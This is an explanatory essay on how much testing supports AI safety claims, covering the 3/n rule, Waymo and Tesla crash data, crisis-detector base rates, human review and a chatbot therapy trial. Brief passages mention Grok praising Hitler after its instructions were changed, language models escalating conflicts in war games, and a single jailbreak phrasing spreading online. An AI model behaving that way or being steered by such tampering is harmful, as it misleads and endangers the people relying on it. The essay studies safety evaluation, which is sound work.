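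The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether systems work under realistic conditions, independently of the officials who buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46, saying it duplicated work done elsewhere in the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called the cut a sign that the Pentagon wanted to adopt AI faster, without the checks it has used since the 1980s. Khlaaf also argued that proper evaluation takes much longer than the Pentagon allowed before it awarded contracts to four AI companies that year. Some of the contracted work was experimental and might not have needed full testing at that stage, but the argument is stronger now that commanders use such models in war.

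Khlaaf cites Grok as an example of what evaluators should look for: it praised Hitler in July 2025 after its maker changed its standing instructions. A supplier or an enemy able to make such a change could also push a military model towards a particular conclusion. The Pentagon made much the same argument against Anthropic, and it applies to every outside supplier.

An enemy who knew which vehicles or phrases confuse a model could exploit them, so the Pentagon has a clear reason to keep test results secret. But it could publish some figures without revealing much, such as the share of proposed targets that reviewers rejected, or the share that later turned out to be wrong, compared with the same figures for teams without the model. It has published neither for Maven. It promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network but did not commit to releasing any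 results. Outsiders have to rely on war games, in which language models have sometimes escalated conflicts, and on inquiries into individual strikes.

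## How much testing a safety claim needs

A small test can easily miss a rare failure, so outsiders could not judge even a perfect score without knowing how many prompts the Pentagon used to test Claude. Given that number, statisticians can calculate how high the failure rate could still be.

### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose a system fails each trial independently with the same probability *p*. It passes all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

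If a chatbot answers 300 test messages without a harmful reply, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its true rate of harmful replies is at most 1%, or 10,000 per million messages. They get this limit by dividing 3 by the number of test messages. A chatbot with a rate above 1% would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests, but this does not mean that a chatbot that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. Testers who want 99% confidence must divide 4.6 by the number of messages instead of 3.

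Drug regulators require the same calculation when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The calculation also works for a subgroup, using only that subgroup's conversations. If 30 of 3,000 test conversations involve a user with psychosis and none of the 3,000 goes wrong, the limit is 0.1% for users in general but 10% for users with psychosis.

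*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that when a trial reports no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and for how long. Failures in financial advice are hard to detect because a bad pension recommendation may look fine for 20 years. A tester who counts it as a success on the day it is given will undercount failures, and running more tests will not correct that.

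### Deaths per mile

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applies this calculation to driverless cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Reported injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so showing the same for injuries would take 3.9 million miles without one.

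By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million driverless miles, close to the RAND figure, but at least two people had died in crashes involving its cars. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* reports that a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, in San Francisco in January 2025. That September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park and was thrown into the path of another car, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a further death in Dallas in August 2026, after the period the mileage covers.

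When failures occur, the upper limit on the failure rate is the rate at which that many failures or fewer would happen only 5% of the time. If *m* is the average number of failures at that rate, then for *k* rare failures e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + … + *m*ᵏ/*k*!) = 0.05. This makes *m* 3.0 for no failures, 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. With two deaths, a company would therefore need about 580 million miles to support the claim that 275 million miles would support with no deaths.

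Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is an observed rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles. The upper limit for the true rate is 2.3, about twice the human rate of 2013. The true rate could be much lower than that, so the limit is not evidence that Waymo is worse than human drivers. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and does not report them separately.

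Waymo's cars probably caused neither crash, since one was stopped at a red light and the motorcyclist hit the other from behind. But a comparison that excludes these deaths must also exclude human drivers who were not at fault, which would lower the human rate. The comparison is also rough because the human rate of 1.09 includes motorways and country roads. That rate counts each death once, although a fatal crash often involves two vehicles and would appear in the record of both, which makes Waymo look worse by comparison. The human rate also changes over time, and was 1.73 in 1994.

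Showing that driverless cars are safer than people takes even longer, unless they are much safer. If they caused 20% fewer deaths, a company would need 5 billion miles of driving for an even chance of showing this with 95% confidence, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This hardly matters at 11 billion miles, because about 100 people would have died, enough for the approximation to work well. But for a car with 80% fewer deaths, the RAND formula gives 177 million miles, which cannot be right, because even a car with no deaths would need 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

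Waymo (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so its cars drove about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, the fleet would reach 580 million miles in under two years but would need about 50 years to reach 11 billion.

### Rare crises and imperfect reviewers

A detector can score well in tests and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alert, if the thing it looks for is rare. This example treats OpenAI's estimate, 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, as the true share in crisis. It uses invented figures for the detector, which flags 95% of people in crisis (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, 1,500 are in crisis and the detector flags 1,425 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985 people. Only 1,425 of the 11,410 alerts are right, or about one in eight.

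A test could easily fail to show this. If testers used 500 conversations with people in crisis and 500 with other people, the same detector would raise 475 correct alerts and five false ones, so 99% of its alerts would be correct. Overall accuracy is misleading too. The detector classifies 99.0% of the million users correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would classify 99.85% correctly.

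Whether one correct alert in eight is good enough depends on what an alert leads to. Showing a crisis line to seven people who don't need it does little harm, but sending the police to their homes could do a lot. With 99.9% specificity, about three in five alerts would be right, though a stricter threshold usually misses more people in crisis.

A similar calculation applies to human review. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 5% of its recommendations. If reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes, 1% of recommendations are still wrong, or 100 in 10,000. If reviewers catch only 20%, 4% are still wrong, or 400 in 10,000. A better model may not help much if people trust it more and check it less carefully. If a new version made mistakes only 1% of the time, but reviewers caught 20% of them instead of 80%, the final error rate would fall only from 1% to 0.8%.

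Measuring how many mistakes reviewers catch takes many cases, because a thousand recommendations with a 5% error rate contain only 50 mistakes. Reviewers who caught all 50 might still miss up to 6% in the long run. An organisation can plant extra mistakes to speed this up, but planted mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes.

### Why old tests lose their value

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future trials will resemble past ones. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many software releases, and the company argues that splitting them by release would leave too little data for each. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the average effect so far, but it gives no strict limit on the current release's death rate. If one release drove the whole fleet for three months without a death, it would cover about 50 million miles, and the upper limit on its death rate would be 6 per 100 million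 miles, over five times the human rate in 2013. Earlier miles are still useful evidence if the new release is similar, but engineers have to judge how similar it is.

Safety claims about new places raise the same problem. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers. Its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there, over which human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes, so a fleet no better than average would have none about 15% of the time. Small samples can also make a fleet look bad. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American insurers' research institute IIHS, found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers overall but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. None of Waymo's cities in the analysis gets much snow, so the results don't show how safely its cars drive in it.

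Cars that run the same software can also fail together. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In April, robotaxis run by the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some on motorways, which seems to have caused several crashes, according to Understanding AI. A fleet might drive for years before it meets the conditions that trigger such a fault, then have many failures in an hour.

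A limit on the failure rate is least reliable when users are adversarial, because they search for failures. Suppose 3,000 ordinary prompts produce no dangerous answer, which gives a limit of 0.1%. If one phrasing in a billion defeats the safeguards, ordinary users will almost never type it. But once someone finds it and posts it online, it may work for everyone who copies it, and the failure rate will then depend on how many people want the dangerous answer.

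### Khlaaf and West's case for fixed thresholds

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies should not decide what failure rate the tests should aim to rule out. They argue that military and other safety-critical uses of foundation models should meet the kind of thresholds that engineers already apply to other dangerous technology.

Khlaaf and West use nuclear power as their example. During the Cold War, the engineer Chauncey Starr developed methods for estimating a technology's risks and comparing them with the risks that society accepts. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should estimate the risk and let others decide how much is acceptable. Khlaaf and West want elected representatives, regulators and the public to make that decision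 for AI.

Engineers often express such thresholds as safety integrity levels (SILs). The last column of this table applies the 3/*n* rule to the thresholds that Khlaaf and West list.

| Level | Highest acceptable chance of failure when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10% | 10 to 100 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 300 |
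| SIL 3 | 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 30,000 |

These levels suit safety functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown. For functions in constant use, engineers set limits per hour.

Khlaaf and West object that AI companies' general benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs, do not establish how often a model fails at a particular military task. They also warn that errors accumulate when one system's output feeds the next. Suppose that software translates an intercepted call, identifies the speaker and estimates how many civilians are nearby. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time. Supporters of rapid adoption say that the US must stay ahead of China, but Khlaaf and West reply that unreliable systems would weaken US forces.

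Models have improved greatly since the paper appeared, so some of its evidence of poor performance is out of date. The case for thresholds does not depend on that evidence, because a better model should meet them more easily. Software can run 30,000 trials in a short time, but it is harder to establish the right answer for each one, such as whether a man in a drone video was a fighter. Khlaaf and West do not propose a threshold for targeting or any other use, and they accept that agreeing on thresholds could take years or decades.

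### Are people the right comparator?

One reply is that a system should only have to do better than the people who do the job now. If a driverless car caused half as many deaths as human drivers, a rule that allowed only a tenth as many would keep it off the road, and people would die in crashes it could have prevented. Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a threshold, partly because models fail in different and less predictable ways than people, and partly because people have used flawed comparisons with human drivers to excuse unreliable cars. These are good reasons to compare carefully, but refusing a safer machine still leads to more deaths. Starr did not face this choice with nuclear reactors, because no human could do their job.

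A net failure rate leaves out some safety problems, including the transfer of risk from one group to another and negligent driving, according to a mailing-list post by the safety engineer Phil Koopman (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025). For example, a fleet could halve total deaths and still kill more pedestrians than human drivers do. The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Waymo's main comparison is with all drivers in the same areas, including drunk ones, so a car that is safer than their average might still be less safe than a sober person driving a new car.

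To argue that a model chooses targets better than staff do, an officer needs error rates for both, measured on the same kind of cases. Without those rates, it is more practical to require the model to meet a fixed threshold.

### Can checks around the model carry the guarantee?

The other reply is that the model itself does not have to meet the threshold if something independent catches its mistakes. Khlaaf and West's table allows for this, since its levels describe how far safeguards must reduce a risk. If a model proposes a dangerous action once in 100 uses, and a separate check misses one in 1,000 of those actions, then one use in 100,000 ends in a dangerous action. Testing the whole system to that standard would take 300,000 failure-free trials. Testing the model and the check separately would take far fewer, including about 3,000 trials in which the check must catch a dangerous action.

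This saving depends on the check failing independently of the model. If 1% of the model's dangerous proposals come from a problem that also makes the check fail, such as a dirty camera that both rely on, the combined rate is about 11 in 100,000 instead of 1. Waymo has not disclosed how independent its onboard checking layer is from the rest of the system.

Simple software checks can enforce only written rules, such as a spending limit or a list of protected sites. A person usually has to judge whether a reply will help someone with depression or whether a target is a fighter. If reviewers catch 80% of mistakes, as assumed, they reduce the risk by a factor of five. They would have to catch at least 90% to reach the factor of ten that even the lowest safety integrity level requires.

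## Crash records of cars on the road

Driving has produced far more public safety data than finance, mental health or military decisions, because US law requires companies to report crashes. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has covered crashes in which driving automation was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The order applies both to driverless cars and to supervised systems such as Tesla's FSD. It does not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the federal data alone.

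### The insurance institute's study

IIHS has done the most careful outside work with these reports. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports on Level 4 cars from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, because companies file updates and sometimes two companies must report the same crash, as Cruise and its owner General Motors did. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents.

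The researchers then dropped 239 more incidents. A person was driving in 107, 88 happened off public roads, and 76 were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. Some incidents fitted more than one of these descriptions. Two others had no usable account of what happened. That left 736 incidents.

Most of the 736 crashes were still too minor for a fair comparison. The human figures come from police records, and people seldom call the police about a scratched bumper, while robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact. So the researchers read the account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They always counted a crash if an airbag opened, but generally didn't if someone complained of pain and left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and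 they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

They counted 159 of the 736 crashes (22%), judging 80 reportable and 79 possibly reportable. Many of the rest were very gentle. The automated car was standing still in 429 of the 736 crashes, and only 14% of those were serious enough to count.

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. This was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same urban areas, who had 4.06 per million over 222 billion miles. Both rates exclude motorways, where Waymo was not yet driving without a human driver.

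Sixty-four crashes is a small sample, so chance could have affected the result. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate is about 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles, and even the upper end is far below the human rate. The intervals for single cities are much wider.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
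|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 (0.7 to 1.6) | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 (1.0 to 2.3) | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 (0.4 to 2.5) | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 (0.4 to 13) | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 (1.0 to 1.6) | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result is based on two crashes and is consistent with a Waymo crash rate from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. (IIHS gives the difference as 4% and the paper as 3%, but this discrepancy hardly matters with so few crashes.) In San Francisco, the upper end of the interval is just below the human rate. The human figure there covers a wide region that includes Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city, where crashes are probably more frequent. The 35% may therefore understate Waymo's advantage.

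The overall figure also compares miles that are split differently among the cities. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Adjusting for this makes little difference. At each city's human crash rate, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes, and Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

The choice of which crashes to count matters much more. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes. Counting all 372 would give Waymo a rate of 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate, while counting only the 25 that the researchers were sure about would give 0.5. Neither rate would be fair to use, but the 68% figure depends on how three people read short and often partly redacted accounts.

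As a check, the researchers looked for mentions of police involvement in each report. They found them for 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. They concluded that their method was, if anything, biased against the driverless cars. That is doubtful, because police were involved in roughly 180 crashes across the three groups, including about 92 in the large last group, and the researchers counted only 159. Officers may have come to some of the crashes only because a robotaxi was involved. Even if Waymo's total rose in proportion, its rate would be about 1.45 per million, which would not change the study's overall conclusion.

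In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human-driven cars, but this difference could be due to chance. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, partly because 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers more miles and uses a more elaborate human benchmark. In September 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, in more than 270 million miles driven up to the end of June. It also said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is the difference between the about 185 injury crashes that happened and the about 1,025 that Waymo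 estimates human drivers would have had, so its accuracy depends on that estimate.

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and official mileage in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. It counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes, because it counts its own crashes per vehicle. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's figures with a human rate per crash would make its crash rate look almost twice as high as it should relative to the human rate. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

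These choices have a large effect in San Francisco. In Waymo's figures up to March 2026, human drivers there have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 in Teoh and colleagues' figures. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from Waymo's narrower area and its weighting towards busy streets. Waymo is right in principle to compare drivers on the same streets, but the 90% reduction it reports for San Francisco depends heavily on a model of where human drivers crash.

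Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes up to March would still have been about 73%, rather than 82%. Crashes in which an airbag opened are a better check, because Waymo makes no such correction to them and an airbag opens whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo had 0.30 of these crashes per million miles and human drivers had 1.68, which is also a reduction of 82%.

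*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper that Waymo uses as a basis for these figures, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and divides crashes into 11 types. Waymo did best in collisions between vehicles at junctions, with 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (interval 87% to 99%). No type was significantly more frequent than for human drivers, though the sample could easily be too small to show a difference in rare types. In the data up to March 2026, rear-end collisions showed the smallest clear improvement, with 73 causing injuries against 139 expected. They made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

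Some object that Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, some of whom are drunk or in old cars. Waymo responds by citing a study with the reinsurance company Swiss Re that used insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries than human drivers of recent car models. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap, but some of those human drivers will also have been drunk.

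David Zipper of MIT argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. Taxi drivers would be the obvious comparison, since they work the same streets at the same hours, but Waymo says no public source gives both their crashes and their miles. Waymo also does not adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, because it lacks the data. Driving late at night is riskier, so the comparison is unfair to Waymo if its cars do more of it than people do.

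The IIHS study and Waymo's analysis are not fully independent. Both use the same crash reports and mileage, which come from Waymo, and Teoh and Kidd have written guidance on such studies with Waymo researchers. But the two studies treat minor crashes and human drivers quite differently, and both find a large reduction. Only a serious error in Waymo's reporting, or several smaller ones in the same direction, would reverse the finding that its service crashes less than the average human driver on city streets. As the previous section explained, the mileage is still too small to draw a conclusion about deaths.

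### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis have a much shorter record. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, reports 14 crashes from their launch in Austin in June 2025 to January 2026. The news site Electrek divided these by about 800,000 paid miles and got one crash every 57,000 miles, or 17.5 per million. It called this nearly four times the rate that Tesla gives for human drivers.

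The two rates count different events, so that conclusion does not follow. The 14 crashes include a car that backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph, another that backed into an object at 2 mph, and a collision with a bus while the Tesla was stopped. The human rate is probably Tesla's estimate for "minor" collisions. In Tesla's *Article 39*, a file of evidence for European regulators, the example of a low-severity collision is an impact that almost sets off the airbags or other restraints, which is far more severe than a bump at 1 mph.

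As a rough illustration, if 22% of Tesla's crashes were police-reportable, as Teoh and colleagues found for Level 4 cars in general, Tesla would have had about three such crashes. That is 3.9 per million miles, close to the 3.48 for human drivers in Austin. With only three crashes, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 11 per million miles, so the robotaxis' crash rate could be anywhere from about a quarter of the human rate to three times that rate.

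The 22% may also be too low for Tesla. It comes from years in which companies had to report almost any contact. NHTSA raised the threshold for property damage in June 2025, the month the Austin service began, so later reports should contain fewer trivial crashes. On the other hand, the 800,000 miles include only paid trips, and any empty miles would lower the rate. The cars also carried safety monitors who could intervene until late January 2026, which matters more than either of these possible errors. The 14 crashes are the ones the monitors did not prevent, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes they did prevent.

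Later reports cover cars without monitors. The blog Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 24 driverless crashes from May to September 2026, in a fleet that had driven nearly 2 million driverless miles by then. That is about 12 per million miles, with an interval of 8 to 18. The rate is lower than 17.5, but the samples are too small to show an improvement. They also don't support the title's claim that the cars have become less safe than humans, because the 24 crashes again include minor ones.

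Supporters have drawn equally strong conclusions from even less data. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) describes two reports for June, in both of which another driver hit a stationary Tesla. Two months later the monthly total had risen to nine, according to Motorhead. The fleet was growing at the time, and Tesla does not publish monthly mileage with the crash reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars were crashing more often per mile or driving more.

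In five of the 43 crashes that Motorhead has counted since July 2025, an employee was driving the car remotely, usually because it had stopped and could not continue by itself. Tesla still reported its automated system as engaged in all five. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Excluding these five crashes gives the software a lower crash rate, but an analyst who does so should also consider how often the software needs a person to take over.

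The Cybercab has made the mileage problem worse. It had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). If 500 Cybercabs averaged 20 miles a day over that time, the rate would be 13 crashes per million miles, but at 200 miles a day it would be 1.3. The best official figure, in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), is an estimate of about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis across both models. This doesn't help much because it counts cars, including parked ones, rather than miles driven.

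### Tesla's claims for supervised driving

Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives the company's February 2026 figures for FSD in the US and Canada as 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles. A major collision generally means one in which an airbag or a similar device goes off. The sample is large enough, but there is disagreement about what Tesla compares this rate with.

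In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief said that a car using FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. Reuters (2026) asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method. Tesla had counted crashes of its own cars in which an airbag deployed, but took its human figure from federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid the calculation using airbag crashes for both figures, the factor fell from ten to about three.

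Tesla says it chose the towing data because they come closest to its own definition of a major collision and do not depend on whether anyone was hurt. But Reuters points out that the same federal data also record whether airbags deployed, so a closer match was available. In November 2025, Tesla removed miles driven with its simpler Autopilot system from the comparison but kept the towing data, and then claimed that FSD was seven times safer.

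Even a factor of three would not measure the effect of FSD, because Teslas on US roads are 4.1 years old on average and other vehicles 12.8, and almost any recent car has automatic emergency braking and other features that older ones lack. It is better to compare Teslas with FSD on to Teslas driven by a person, which Tesla itself calls the most valid comparison. Koopman made this comparison for highways in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, using the November 2025 figures. Teslas went 8.9 million miles between major collisions with FSD on, 1.8 times the 5 million they went when people drove them with the usual safety features.

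Tesla's evidence for European regulators compares the same two groups on North American roads in 2025. FSD had 69% fewer major collisions on main roads, 50% fewer on busier urban streets and 40% fewer on local ones. EVwire reports Tesla's figure for highways as a 44.7% reduction, which matches Koopman's factor of 1.8. Splitting the miles by road type improves the comparison, because crashes are rarer on highways, which make up 63% of FSD miles but 46% of the miles people drive themselves.

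The two groups still differ within each type of road. Tesla acknowledges that it does not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the situation was, and describes its results as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, so if they prefer to drive manually in fog or around roadworks, the manual group will include more of the difficult miles.

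Tesla's rule for assigning crashes may add to the bias. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. Suppose FSD drifts towards a barrier, the driver takes over and the car hits something eight seconds later. Tesla would leave that crash out of the FSD total, and might well count it as manual driving. Koopman also mentions several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it never received data because the impact had destroyed the equipment that sends it. These missing data weaken comparisons with national figures more than comparisons between two groups of Teslas, since a bad enough crash destroys the equipment in both groups.

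These totals also leave out collisions that the driver prevents. Former Tesla employees told Reuters about videos in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had not recognised people on a pedestrian crossing. Reuters did not see the videos, and the employees reviewed failures as part of their job, so the drives they saw were not a representative sample.

In Europe, Tesla's test drivers covered 793,000 miles with FSD and had no collision that Tesla attributes to the system. By the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, this would rule out only a rate above 3.8 per million miles. Tesla reports about 0.19 major collisions per million miles in North America, so a test of this size could not rule out a rate many times higher than that.

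Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving, and that Tesla's report supports no useful conclusion. That is a little too strong for the comparison between Teslas. If bias alone explained the result on main roads, manual miles there would have to be about three times as dangerous as those driven with FSD, for reasons unrelated to FSD. Differences in weather, time of day and drivers could perhaps account for that much, but probably not much more. The figures therefore make it unlikely that switching FSD on greatly increases severe crashes, but they don't establish that it prevents any.

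### Senator Markey's criticism and the missing data

In June 2026 two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims. In their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), they object to the towing data, the age of the other cars, the five-second rule and the crashes that Tesla's equipment fails to transmit. The first three objections come from Reuters and the last from Koopman, so the letter gives the criticism political support but adds no new evidence.

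More usefully, the senators want the federal data to include every company's miles, fleet size, road types and driving conditions, along with the method behind any public safety claim. They also want companies to report dangerous events other than crashes, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking an ambulance. NHTSA has described its order as a way to detect defects early, not to compare companies. The senators answer that companies use safety statistics to promote their cars anyway, while the regulator lacks the data to check them.

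Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place, and want NHTSA to stop accepting fully redacted crash accounts. They also warn that reading every account by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. Mileage alone would be less useful for judging Tesla's safety than Waymo's, because safety on supervised miles also depends on the driver, but it would replace estimates like Electrek's.

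According to the senators, Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds the details of its crashes as confidential business information. NHTSA appears to have the power to reject such claims. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deaths in these redacted records in November. A system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it. To tell whether it did, readers need the account of what happened, which investigators can obtain but the public usually can't.

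### What a crash rate leaves out

A crash rate pools many software releases, so it does not show how safe the current one is. The IIHS study ends in December 2024, a year before Waymo published a description of its current system, which includes a vision-language model. About four-fifths of Waymo's 270 million miles came after the study ended, so Waymo's larger totals are more up to date.

Waymo's cars now drive enough miles to compare software releases on ordinary crashes, but not on deaths. They cover about 50 million miles a quarter, which at the rate in the IIHS study means about 64 police-reportable crashes. If a release halved the rate, to about 32 crashes a quarter, the change would usually be clear within a quarter. If it cut the rate by a fifth, to about 51, the change would usually be too small to distinguish from chance. Outsiders would also need to know which release each car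 was running.

It is harder still to say how much of a low crash rate is due to the foundation model. A driverless car has no driver who could be drunk, texting or asleep, and that would be equally true if it ran a much simpler program. Waymo's staff can also advise its cars remotely when the software is uncertain. To measure the model's contribution, a company would have to randomly assign different versions of the software to otherwise identical cars and run them on the same roads. None of the published crash rates come from such an experiment.

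## Randomised trials with human users

Researchers have run randomised trials of chatbots but not of cars. Because chance decides who gets the chatbot, large enough groups start out similar in illness, motivation and everything else, so a clear difference at the end probably comes from what they were given. Trials also measure what happens to people, which a test of a model's answers can't.

A control group matters a great deal in mental health because people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would then improve anyway. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash. Their depression scores fell by 0.93 standard deviations within 10 weeks, a large change, but everyone in the study used the chatbot, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement was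 due to it. In the trial of Therabot, people still waiting for treatment improved more than half as much in eight weeks as those who had the chatbot.

### Therabot

Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published the Therabot trial in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many fitted more than one description. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot, prompted them daily to use it for four weeks, and made its use optional for another four. The other 104 went on a waiting list.

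National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that average scores on a depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 27, fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group after four weeks. The average fall in the Therabot group exceeded the five points that researchers often count as meaningful for a patient. But only the 3.5-point difference between the groups can be attributed to Therabot, and that is close to 3.3 points, another common standard for the smallest difference that matters to patients.

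Anxiety fell by 0.84 standard deviations more with Therabot than without it, and weight concerns fell by 0.82 more. The 95% intervals are wide (0.38 to 1.30 for anxiety and 0.26 to 1.37 for weight concerns), so the true effects could be modest or very large. The result for weight concerns is also weak evidence about treating anorexia or bulimia. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that the people in that part of the trial were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have an established one.

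A waiting list is a weak comparator. People on it know that they are missing out, while people with a new app expect it to help and get a daily reminder that someone is interested in how they feel. The trial can't separate these effects from the effect of the therapy. About 27% of the participants were also receiving other treatment. The trial is therefore evidence that Therabot is better than waiting, which is useful to know where people wait a year for a therapist, but not that it is as good as a therapist. Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health calls for a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy in its own summary, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*.

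Staff monitored Therabot throughout the trial, so the results may also not hold for the chatbot alone. They checked all of its replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Users sent about 26,000 messages, so if Therabot answered each one once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. They made one correction for every eight users. At that rate, a million people using Therabot without supervision would get about 130,000 inappropriate replies over the same period, and nobody would contact them afterwards to correct the errors.

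### Later trials of therapy chatbots

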